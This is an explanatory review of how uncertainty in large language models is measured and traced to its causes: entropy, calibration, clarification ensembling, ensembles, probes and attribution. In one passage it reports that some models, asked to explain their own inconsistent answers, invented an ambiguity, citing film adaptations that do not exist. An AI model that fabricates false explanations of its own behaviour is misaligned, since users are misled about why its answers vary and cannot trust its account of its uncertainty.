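# Can interpretability explain why a large language model is uncertain?

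## What a confidence score says and leaves out

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. Researchers therefore give an answer, or the question behind it, a number that estimates how far a user can trust the result. They call this uncertainty quantification. When the number indicates doubt, a system can decline to answer, fetch a document, ask the user what they meant or use more computation on the problem.

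Those actions suit different causes of doubt, and a single confidence score does not distinguish between the causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes interpretability as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. Interpretability might therefore help by finding the reason for the doubt inside the network. Judging whether it can first requires understanding how the usual scores are produced.

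### From next-token probabilities to a score

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. It turns each token into a list of numbers, transforms these lists through a stack of layers, and at the end computes one raw number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

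p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the program always picks the most likely token, it returns the same answer every time, but if it picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, it can return different answers to the same question.

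Token entropy measures how spread out the next-token distribution is:

H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is zero when one token has probability 1, 0.33 for a 90/10 split between two tokens, 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) for an even split, and 1.39 for four equally likely tokens. Since an answer contains many tokens, a method has to combine their entropies, usually by taking the mean or the maximum. Every extra token also lowers the probability of the whole sequence, so long answers look uncertain just because they are long. Many methods correct for this by dividing by the number of tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use this correction in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

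A more serious fault is that token entropy mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about its wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are three different strings, but a model that spreads its probability over them is not uncertain about the capital. Semantic entropy removes this effect by sampling several answers (Farquhar and colleagues used ten), grouping those that mean the same, and computing the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong in the same group if a second language model judges that each logically implies the other in the context of the question. If ten samples all have different wordings, but eight mean Paris and two mean Lyon, the entropy is 2.30 nats over the strings and 0.50 over the meanings. This version, which only counts samples, is called discrete semantic entropy and needs no access to the model's probabilities.

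The score depends on how answers are grouped by meaning. One model, when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes gave just the year and sometimes the full date. The grouping step treated these as different meanings, so the score wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

A simpler related score is agreement between samples, the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. In the Paris case, it is eight in ten. More refined versions build a graph whose links record how similar each pair of answers is. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks. Two graph-based scores did best overall, although rankings changed with the task and with whether the model reasoned before answering. Any agreement score can be perfect when the answer is wrong, because a model can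 repeat the same mistake in every sample. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes GPT-4 repeatedly dating Google's announcement of Android to June 2007, when it came in November.

The last common score is verbal confidence, which a model gives when asked how sure it is. This works even with commercial models whose makers do not release token probabilities. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 models answer 200 private multiple-choice questions, choosing from A to D and giving a probability from 0 to 100. They caution that the stated number may partly reflect how a model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request, as well as the model's underlying uncertainty.

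### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if, among all the answers that receive confidence p, a share p is correct:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and 60 are right, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.20. Expected calibration error sorts answers into bins by confidence, computes this gap for each bin and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result changes with the number of bins, which is why ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses blindly among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

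Five of the 15 models did worse than that blind guesser, several of them despite reasonable accuracy. The benchmark's main finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, is less well supported, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (82.7% accurate) and Claude Opus 4.6 have the same reported Brier score, 0.103. The Brier score also measures more than calibration. A model that is always right and always reports 100% confidence scores zero, while the blind guesser scores 0.1875, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

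AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two right answers have entropies of 0.1 and 0.5, and two wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.9. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

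Confidence scores can be well calibrated but rank answers poorly, or the reverse. Halving every score of a well-calibrated model makes it badly calibrated but doesn't change the AUROC, because the answers keep the same order. If every answer instead gets the model's overall accuracy as its score, calibration is perfect but the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for the ordinary entropy of token sequences. The models date from 2023, so the difference between the two methods matters more than the absolute scores. Farquhar and colleagues also state that semantic entropy detects answers that vary arbitrarily from one run to the next but misses errors that a model has learned and repeats consistently.

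Calibration and AUROC both measure a confidence score only against whether the answer was right. A score can do very well on both and carry no information about why the model was uncertain.

### Three questions, one score

Suppose a model splits evenly between two answers on each of three questions. One asks which side a fair coin will show on its next toss. Another is "Who is the female singer on Gimme Shelter?", a real search query with two good answers, Merry Clayton on the recording and Lisa Fischer on tour. The last asks what the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Farquhar and colleagues report a model that answered sometimes with the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes with G12D. The exact 50/50 splits are an assumption made for the arithmetic; for each question it runs

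−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5) = 0.69 nats

| Question | Answers at 50% each | Entropy (nats) | What would remove the uncertainty | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next toss of a fair coin | Heads, tails | 0.69 | Nothing available before the toss | Accept it and give the odds |
| Singer on "Gimme Shelter" | Merry Clayton, Lisa Fischer | 0.69 | Knowing which performance the user means | Ask the user |
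| Target of sotorasib | KRAS G12C, KRAS G12D | 0.69 | The missing fact | Look it up |

Switching to another score does not help. In all three cases, the two answers differ in meaning, so semantic entropy is also 0.69, and agreement between samples is about one half. A calibrated verbal confidence would be 50% for the coin and the drug. For the singer, it would be 50% if the user had one performance in mind and 100% if the marker accepts either name.

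The benchmark of ffrench-Constant and colleagues contains a similar pair of questions. One asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel, and the other asks for the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. A model could honestly report 25% confidence on both, even though anyone with the book can answer the first and only someone who saw or photographed the kiosk that day can answer the second.

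The wrong response to uncertainty wastes effort. A search can't reveal the coin's next toss, and a user who asks what a drug targets probably can't tell the model which of two protein variants is correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, measured something close to this on 1,832 real search questions, 58.5% of them ambiguous. They rewrote each ambiguous question to have a single reading, which is the best any clarifying exchange could achieve. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, which mostly lacked the facts.

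By default, the six models in that experiment asked for clarification or declined to answer on only about 3% of questions. Baan and colleagues then showed each model ten of its own sampled answers and let it choose a strategy, which improved accuracy. But the models still struggled to tell the two causes apart. Some invented an ambiguity to explain their own factual inconsistencies. For example, they cited film adaptations that do not exist to explain why their answers named several actors for one role.

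### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have long divided uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that a given model cannot resolve, so more training data does not reduce it. More data does reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Shorinwa and colleagues illustrate the aleatoric kind with tomorrow's temperature and the epistemic kind with the seventh decimal of the square root of 2. GPT-4o mini gave that digit as 6, but it is 5.

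The uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, and the uncertainty about the drug question is epistemic. The singer is harder to classify. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, class ambiguous prompts as aleatoric, arguing that even a perfect model could not answer "What is the capital of this country?" without more context. This puts the singer in the same class as the coin, even though one short question to the user would remove the doubt about the singer and nothing would remove the doubt about the coin. Other definitions divide the two types differently, and some contradict one another.

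The division has a standard mathematical form. Let x be the question, Y the answer and θ the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Many parameter settings would fit the training data about equally well, so the formula treats θ as uncertain too and gives each setting a weight:

H(Y | x) = E[H(Y | x, θ)] + I(Y; θ | x)

The left-hand side is total entropy. To compute it, average the predictions of all the plausible models and take the entropy of that average.

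The next term is expected entropy, the average of the entropies of each model's separate prediction. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) interprets it as the uncertainty about Y that would remain if the true parameters were known. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that it is called aleatoric because fixing one hypothesis removes the doubt about which hypothesis is right, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the outcome itself.

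The final term is mutual information, the amount that learning θ would reveal about Y. It measures disagreement between the plausible models. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) notes that it is zero when all hypotheses agree. Practitioners can't average over every possible setting of the parameters, so they train a small set of models, called an ensemble. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the usual approximation, which is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions.

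Total entropy splits into expected entropy and mutual information, which point to different causes of uncertainty, as an ensemble of two members shows. On the coin, both members give 50/50, so the average is also 50/50. Total entropy is 0.69, each member's entropy is 0.69, and mutual information is zero. On the drug, if one member is certain of G12C and the other is certain of G12D, the average is again 50/50 with an entropy of 0.69. But each member's entropy is zero, so the whole 0.69 is mutual information. If the members lean 90/10 in opposite directions, the total is still 0.69, of which 0.33 is expected entropy and 0.37 is mutual information (the parts are rounded).

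For the question about the singer, both members may well have learned about both recordings and give each a probability of 50%, which produces the same numbers as the coin. The formula also fails if neither member learned the drug's target and both spread probability evenly over the possible answers. Mutual information is then zero, so the formula classifies a gap in knowledge as aleatoric uncertainty.

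Training several large language models is also very expensive, and most users have only one. With a single fixed θ, mutual information is zero by construction, so all 0.69 nats count as expected entropy, whatever caused the uncertainty. Some researchers approximate an ensemble by fine-tuning a small set of added weights several times. It is a separate problem whether any method can recover the cause from one model, because different sources of uncertainty can provably produce the same outputs.

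### What "why is it uncertain?" can mean

People who ask why a model is uncertain may want to know where in the text the uncertainty arises. In the sotorasib answer, the model is confident about "KRAS G12" but uncertain whether the next token should be C or D. *U-Space* (2026) argues that scalar estimates do not show where uncertainty arises or how it develops during reasoning. It projects the model's internal state at each token onto a small set of interpretable directions to map uncertainty along the text. The source may also be in the prompt, as with the phrase "on Gimme Shelter", which does not specify a performance.

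They may instead want to know what kind of uncertainty it is. The traditional labels are aleatoric and epistemic, and several surveys propose finer ones. Liu and colleagues distinguish uncertainty in the input, the reasoning, the parameters and the prediction. Ou and colleagues call the two-way split "too crude" for language models and divide uncertainty among the input, the parameters, the token distribution and the decoding step, which picks tokens.

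Someone who asks why a model is uncertain may want to know what change would remove the uncertainty. This is the question that matters when deciding what to do next. It also gives the most usable definition of a source of uncertainty, as the factor whose change would reduce it.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A map of the text shows similar peaks where the model chooses between Merry and Lisa and between C and D, but it does not show that the user could resolve one and a reference work the other. The label "aleatoric", on Liu and colleagues' definition, covers both the coin and the singer. Only identifying what change would help separates all three cases. An experimenter can also test this by supplying the missing context or fact and checking whether the entropy falls. In Baan and colleagues' experiment, semantic entropy fell by an average of 54% after clarification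 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 1.7% for OLMo3-7B, another small open model.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers have only recently become interested in using the model's internals for this purpose. Shorinwa and colleagues found the connections between interpretability and uncertainty quantification "relatively unexplored". They suggested that internal states might help distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, citing one early result in which small classifiers used a model's internal states to predict the confidence of a larger model. In 2025, researchers called for more granular interpretability. In November 2026, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues still judged in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that most methods use token probabilities or the meanings of sampled answers, and that methods using the internals remain under-explored.

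A layer is one stage of the model's computation. A hidden state is the vector, often thousands of numbers long, that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Each layer uses the current hidden states to compute a contribution and adds it to them, so a token's vector is a running sum of the layers' contributions so far. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits.

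Liang and colleagues use this order of events to argue for examining the model's internal states. The hidden state determines the token distribution, which determines the probabilities of the possible meanings, but neither step can be reversed. Different hidden states can yield the same distribution. If the only evidence of what caused an uncertainty is lost in these steps, no analysis of the output will find the cause. In one small example, the sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, so semantic entropy was low, but the hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty.

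So far the measured benefit is modest. Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was correct, first from features of the sampled meanings, then with the token distribution and hidden states added. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the additions raised AUROC from 0.871 to 0.908 on one set of trivia questions and from 0.796 to 0.807 on a multiple-choice test. These tests measured only how well the classifiers predicted correctness, so they don't show whether hidden states hold more information about the source of uncertainty than the outputs do.

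A classifier like this, trained to predict a property from hidden states, is called a probe. In its simplest form, it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, so that after training, a single pass through the model can replace repeated sampling. A probe's success shows that the hidden states contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues urge caution about what researchers conclude from the presence of information alone. Probes can also fail on unfamiliar material. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, a probe for correctness performed worse when the questions differed from those it was trained on.

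A sparse autoencoder breaks the hidden state into parts without being given a target property. Networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as its own direction in the vector space, with slight overlap between directions. The autoencoder is a separate, smaller network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a large dictionary of these directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "expresses doubt", which is their interpretation and can be wrong.

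Researchers test whether a feature affects behaviour by intervening while the model runs. Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states. Boosting a feature, for example to twice its normal strength, is a form of steering because it adds more of that feature's direction. Suppression sets a feature or another component to zero.

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) reports the effects of boosting and suppressing the 20 features most closely tied to uncertainty. On 34 examples where the model had wrongly failed to express uncertainty, boosting the features to 1.5 times their strength corrected 23, and boosting them to 2.5 times corrected 32. On examples where the model had rightly expressed uncertainty, suppressing the same features cut the rate of correct expression from 99% to zero. This is good evidence that the features help cause expressions of doubt. But they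 had almost no effect when the model had to give a numerical confidence rating instead. Tripling their strength moved only one of 241 overconfident errors off the top score of 5.

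## Finding the source by varying the prompt, the model and the sampling

A direct way to find out why a model is uncertain is to change one thing at a time and see whether its answers become more consistent. If they do when the question is more specific, the original question was probably ambiguous, and if they do when the model is given a retrieved document, it probably lacked a fact. Most methods of this kind need only the model's text output, so they also work on commercial models whose internals outsiders cannot see.

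Researchers can also test the diagnosis by removing the suspected source of uncertainty. If the diagnosis is right, this should lower the entropy more than removing something else. A label read from a hidden state would have to pass the same test before anyone could rely on it.

### Clarifying the question in several ways

An ensemble keeps the question fixed and varies the model. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, do the opposite. They keep the model fixed and vary the question, in three steps:

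1. A language model writes several clarifications, each of which gives the question a single reading. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification is that the country is the US.
2. The model under study answers each clarified question ten times. Grouping the answers by meaning gives a probability distribution over answers for each clarification.
3. Averaging these distributions gives an overall distribution, whose entropy splits into two parts.

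With C for the clarification, the split is

H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E[H(Y | x, C)]

This is the formula for model ensembles with C in place of θ, but its two terms mean different things here. Mutual information now measures how much the answer depends on how the prompt is read, so it counts as ambiguity. The other term is the average entropy that remains after clarification.

The question about the singer on "Gimme Shelter" could refer to the recording or the tour, and in this example the two readings are equally likely. If the user means the recording, the model gives Merry Clayton a probability of 0.9 and Lisa Fischer 0.1. If the user means the tour, these probabilities are reversed. The numbers match those of the two ensemble members that leaned 90/10 in opposite directions, so total entropy is again 0.69 nats. Asking the user which performance they mean would reduce it to 0.33 nats,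 which is the model's uncertainty about who sang on each occasion. The difference, 0.37 nats after rounding, is due to ambiguity and makes up slightly more than half of the total.

A proper clarification would not change the answers to the cancer drug question, so the ambiguity term is zero and all 0.69 nats remain. The method therefore distinguishes the singer question from the drug question, but it can't distinguish the drug question from the coin question, because no clarification helps with the coin either. To interpret the remaining uncertainty as epistemic, Hou and colleagues must assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and they concede that this departs from the traditional definition.

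The total in this formula is also not the entropy of the model's answers to the original question. If a model always answers "Merry Clayton" to that question, the entropy of its answers is zero, yet the method can still find 0.37 nats of ambiguity once it spells out the possible readings. This helps detect ambiguous questions, but the method measures how much the answer depends on the reading, which the model's answers to the original question may never have shown.

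Hou and colleagues tested whether the ambiguity term is higher for questions that human annotators had marked as ambiguous. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than an unambiguous one. On 200 search queries from a dataset called AmbigQA, with GPT-3.5 answering and GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the ambiguity term reached 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.536 for an ensemble made by changing the worked examples in the prompt. Its AUROC rose to 0.898 when the clarifications came from the dataset's own annotations, so poor clarifications caused much of the error. The researchers also clarified the clarified questions again, and the ambiguity term dropped substantially, as it should.

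The method still treats any two answers as either matching or not. Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, use degrees of similarity instead. They convert each answer into a vector, build a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers and compute the entropy from the table's eigenvalues. Two answers with the same meaning give zero and two unrelated answers give 0.69, as before, but two answers with a similarity of 0.5 give 0.56. Using degrees of similarity raised the AUROC for ambiguity on AmbigQA from 0.635 to 0.692 with the model Phi-4, but only from 0.595 to 0.604 with the larger LLaMA 4 Maverick. With 200 questions, the second difference is too small to mean much.

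*Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models* (2026), a case study on turning clinical questions into database queries, uses a similar split to decide what happens next. If the readings of a question differ but the output is stable within each reading, the system asks for clarification. If there is one clear reading but the output is unstable, a person reviews the query. If both problems occur, both steps follow, and if neither does, the system answers. The cutoff between high and low is usually the median, so about half of the questions count as highly ambiguous even if the whole set is clear.

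### What counts as a clarification

If the text added to clarify the drug question contained the answer, the model's uncertainty would fall, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the question had been unclear. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, set out three conditions to prevent such errors. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film.

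- **Uniqueness:** the clarified question has exactly one correct answer.
- **Faithfulness:** that answer is also a correct answer to the original question. A question about who voiced Mowgli fails this condition.
- **Answer equivalence:** two clarifications count as the same if they lead to the same answer.

Under these conditions, each correct answer matches exactly one class of clarifications, so the number of correct answers equals the number of readings that matter. The drug question has one correct answer, so it is unambiguous whatever the model knows. But the definition is too broad, because it treats every question with several correct answers as ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a benchmark of questions with known sources of uncertainty, includes "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." Either faction is a correct answer, and the user doesn't need to clarify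 the question.

Tang and colleagues also argue that ambiguity depends on the model. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question has, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers a particular model can give. Suppose a model knows only the 2016 film, and a stronger model supplies both clarifications. If the weaker model answers "Scarlett Johansson" to both, the ambiguity term in clarification ensembling is 0. If it guesses among other names for the 1967 film, the term is 0.69, the same as if it knew both answers.

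The CircleClar method prompts a model to list all plausible answers and to write, for each one, a clarification of the question that would make it correct. It then gives the same model each clarified question several times and keeps the corresponding answer only if the model repeats it often enough. If no answers remain, the model should decline to answer. If one remains, it should give that answer, and if several remain, it should ask the user.

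CircleClar recovered the set of answers available to the model better than the competing methods in seven of twelve model-dataset combinations. When Tang and colleagues labelled questions as ambiguous according to each model's knowledge, most of the competing methods detected them at close to chance. The comparison somewhat favours CircleClar because the reference labels rest on a similar check of whether the model returns to a known answer when given its clarification. Like any agreement score, CircleClar also accepts a false answer that the model repeats every time.

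The rule for choosing an action is more doubtful. Under it, a model that knows only the 2016 film would answer without asking, and a user who meant the 1967 film would get the wrong name. If the model can search the web, it would do better to ask which film the user means and then look up the answer. The question's ambiguity therefore matters even when the model doesn't know the answer for every reading. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model recognises but cannot answer.

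### Changing one stage at a time

Clarification ensembling separates ambiguity from all other sources of uncertainty. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) also try to separate gaps in knowledge from the randomness of decoding. They vary one stage of the process while holding the others fixed, collect five answers and compute their semantic entropy.

To measure input ambiguity, GPT-5-nano writes five paraphrases of the question, and the model answers each one, always choosing the most likely token. To measure decoding randomness, the model answers the original question five times with random sampling. To measure knowledge gaps, five slightly different copies of the model each answer the original question once. The copies are made with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a small correction BA, the product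 of two thin matrices. All five copies are trained on the same data, but with different random seeds.

A high score on the first measure is a reason to ask the user, a high knowledge score is a reason to retrieve information, and a high decoding score is a reason to change the sampling settings. Taparia and colleagues tested how well the scores predicted wrong answers on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

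| AUROC for predicting errors | Paraphrases (input) | LoRA copies (knowledge) | Repeated sampling (decoding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma 3 27B | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| GSM8K, Gemma 3 27B | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On trivia, the paraphrase and sampling scores help predict failure. The failure rate was 17% when both were low and 83% when both were high. On mathematics, most of the scores are close to chance, and 0.334 means that wrong answers usually received lower uncertainty scores than right ones. The mathematics figures deserve less weight because the paper describes two rules for marking answers, one based on shared wording and one on logical equivalence, and either could misjudge a long worked solution.

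Surprisingly, the knowledge score is no better than guessing on trivia, where missing facts should matter most. This is probably because the five copies share a pretrained model and therefore most of its gaps. Gemma 3 27B consistently named *The Gangster* as Walter Matthau's first film, although the reference answer is *The Kentuckian*. If all five copies repeat that mistake, the knowledge score is zero.

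Taking a single answer from each copy also discards information. In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) had used such copies as a sample of plausible models, but they computed mutual information from each copy's full probabilities on multiple-choice questions. If one copy is split 90/10 between two options and another is split 60/40 in the same direction, both choose the same answer, so the entropy over the chosen answers is zero. The mutual information is 0.06, which is small but reflects the difference between the copies.

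Taparia and colleagues state that their three components don't add up to one total, because an ambiguous prompt can also make sampled answers vary more. On the singer question, paraphrasing and repeated sampling could each produce an even split and a score of 0.69. These scores would add up to 1.39, twice the entropy of the answers. A component therefore can't be read as a share of the uncertainty, unlike the 0.37 in clarification ensembling.

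Changing the decoding also reveals a weakness in the removal test. If the program always picks the most likely token, repeated answers to the coin, singer and drug questions all have zero entropy, even though the model has no new information about the toss, the user's meaning or the drug. A fall in entropy supports a diagnosis only if the change supplied something relevant to the answer.

### Whether rewording measures ambiguity

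Taparia and colleagues illustrate input ambiguity with the question "Which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10th December 1993?" Five paraphrases produced a score of 0.72. But the question specifies the composer, the country and the day, so it seems to have only one reading. If a model has not learned the answer, its response is a guess, which a small change in wording can alter.

The opposite error is also possible. Faithful paraphrases of an ambiguous question keep its ambiguity, but if the model interprets them all the same way, its answers agree and the score is zero.

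In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) also point out that a language model has to interpret a question before rephrasing it, so it may choose one reading and remove the ambiguity that the test is meant to detect. They instead reword questions using fixed rules that need no understanding of the question, such as replacing a word with a dictionary synonym, changing "Who" to "Which person" or adding "Hey so" at the start. On ambiguous questions about images, their approach reached an AUROC of 0.708, compared with 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the questions freely. The free paraphrases also made the measured uncertainty lower than it was without any rewording.

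The rules do not isolate ambiguity either. In one test with Gemma 3 27B, the method flagged 376 of 540 ambiguous questions and 46 of 180 clear ones. Counting questions made up 22 of those 46, and on these the model was probably unsure what it saw. Most of the ambiguous questions that the method missed did not make clear which object they referred to, and for many of these the model gave only one or two different answers across all the rewordings.

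Chen and colleagues then used the unstable rewordings to help the model answer again. On AmbigQA questions with an added Wikipedia passage, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 12.2% to 26.5% for ambiguous questions and from 16.3% to 34.4% for unambiguous ones. The method was aimed at ambiguity, but it helped at least as much on questions that annotators had judged unambiguous. Sensitivity to wording is a good sign that an answer is fragile, but these results suggest that it doesn't reliably identify the cause.

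### Predicting errors and naming causes

The AUROCs that Taparia and colleagues report do not show whether the labels are right. A score labelled "input ambiguity" can predict errors because it actually detects missing knowledge. A correct measure of ambiguity can fail to predict errors, for instance if the grader accepts an answer to any reasonable reading of the prompt.

*Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs* (Guo, Tsai and Lin, 2025) has the same problem. It divides uncertainty among surface wording, ambiguity, knowledge and slips made while generating the answer. A model paraphrases a question, clarifies it, answers it and then checks its answer. The ambiguity score is the change in meaning between paraphrase and clarification, and the knowledge score is the entropy of the checked answers. The score for surface wording compares only the text of the questions, so it can't show whether a change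 of wording affects the answer.

Guo and colleagues tested the scores by using them to predict which questions a model would get right less than 70% of the time. Across three datasets, AUROCs ranged from 0.868 to 0.955 for the knowledge score and from 0.448 to 0.526 for the ambiguity score. They suggest that the ambiguity score did poorly because two of the datasets contain short, clear questions. If so, the test is weak evidence about whether the score detects ambiguity.

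The high figures for knowledge are not strong evidence either. The entropy of the checked answers rises when the answers vary for any reason, and when a model's answers to a question vary widely, many of them are usually wrong. Guo and colleagues accept that their scores may not fully separate the sources. *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models* has a similar limitation. It separates the effects of prompting, context and the processing of inputs such as images, but judges each component by how well it tracks the rate of false answers.

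### Reading the disagreement

A model's answers may contain clues to why it is uncertain that are lost if we only count their different meanings. When asked "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?", a model sometimes named Robert Borden and added that he served until July, and sometimes named Arthur Meighen and added that he took office in July. The model evidently had both facts, and its uncertainty was about which part of the year the question meant.

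Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, automate this kind of reading. They collect ten answers to each question and keep the questions with an entropy above 0.89. They then give each question and its ten answers to a second model, usually OpenAI's o1-mini, which attributes the disagreement to ambiguity, a knowledge gap or both. If it finds a knowledge gap, they prompt it again to identify the missing fact. For a question about a torch, half of the answers began with electrical energy and half with chemical energy, and the second model identified what a battery stores as the missing fact.

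Nan and colleagues tested the labels by clarifying every question and measuring the uncertainty again. If the labels are right, uncertainty should fall most for the questions labelled ambiguous.

| Fall in entropy after clarification | Labelled ambiguous | Labelled both | Labelled knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 3 8B | 37.1% | 28.1% | 24.3% |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 42.1% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
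| OpenBookQA, Llama 3 8B | 67.1% | 53.8% | 51.7% |
| OpenBookQA, GPT-3.5 | 27.7% | 23.8% | 23.7% |

The order matches the prediction in all four rows. It also held when Llama 3 8B diagnosed its own answers, so it does not depend on a stronger second model. But the differences are modest. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, clarification removed about half of the entropy from Llama's supposed knowledge gaps. For GPT-3.5, the labels made a difference of only four percentage points.

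Clarification may not explain all of the fall. Ten answers give a noisy estimate of entropy, and the researchers selected questions with high estimates. Some of those estimates were high by chance and would probably be lower on a second attempt, even with the question unchanged. This could inflate every figure in the table, although it would not alone explain the consistent order. Asking the original questions again would show how large the effect is.

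Nan and colleagues tested the missing facts separately, on difficult physics and chemistry questions. They searched the web for the concept that the second model had identified and added a short explanation to the prompt. GPT-4o's entropy fell by 46.5% in physics, and its accuracy rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. Llama 3 8B's entropy fell by 13.3%, and its accuracy rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. The researchers examined 40 questions by hand and found that 23 answers were still wrong after the explanation was added, usually because of faulty logic or calculation. The large gains for GPT-4o are good evidence that the added text was useful, but showing that the model had lacked that particular fact would also require testing an equally relevant passage about something else. Nan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true labels to compare with their diagnoses.

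Inferring the source of uncertainty from disagreement also requires the answers to differ. *Why Don't You Know?* tests this with 539 sets of matched questions, each containing a clear question with one answer, a version with several acceptable answers and a version that lacks the information needed to answer it. The five models almost never asked for clarification of the incomplete questions. They settled on one reading and answered consistently, so they appeared less uncertain on these questions than on clear questions they got wrong.

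The benchmark scores each method with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for random ranking and 1 for perfect ranking. For semantic entropy, the ratio fell from 0.589 on clear questions to 0.444 when incomplete questions were added. Many incomplete questions would never pass the entropy threshold that Nan and colleagues use to decide what to diagnose. Clarification ensembling can still detect them because it introduces the different readings itself, but only if the model that writes the clarifications produces those readings.

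## Attributing uncertainty to parts of the input

Clarification ensembling measures how much of a question's entropy comes from ambiguity, but it gives one number for the whole question, so a user who wants a better answer still has to work out which words to change. Attribution methods try to help by dividing a quantity among the words or phrases of the input.

Most attribution methods explain a prediction by dividing an answer's score among the input words, so that each word's share shows how much it raised or lowered the score. To explain uncertainty, researchers divide an entropy or a variance instead, which can give very different results. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, give the example of an outcome that follows a bell curve centred on input X, with a standard deviation equal to input Z. The best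 prediction is always X, so X gets all the credit for the prediction. But Z determines how far the outcome is likely to be from that prediction, so any explanation of the uncertainty has to include Z.

### Dividing a fall in entropy

The usual rule for dividing the total is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a payoff among cooperating players. Here the players are the ambiguous phrases in a question, and the payoff is the fall in entropy when someone clarifies them. For a set A of phrases with clarifications C(A), the payoff is

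v(A) = H(Y | x) − E[H(Y | x, C(A))]

To find one phrase's share, put the phrases in a random order, clarify them one at a time and note how much the entropy falls when that phrase's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of this fall over all possible orders:

φ(k) = Σ [|A|! (n − |A| − 1)! / n!] × [v(A ∪ {k}) − v(A)]

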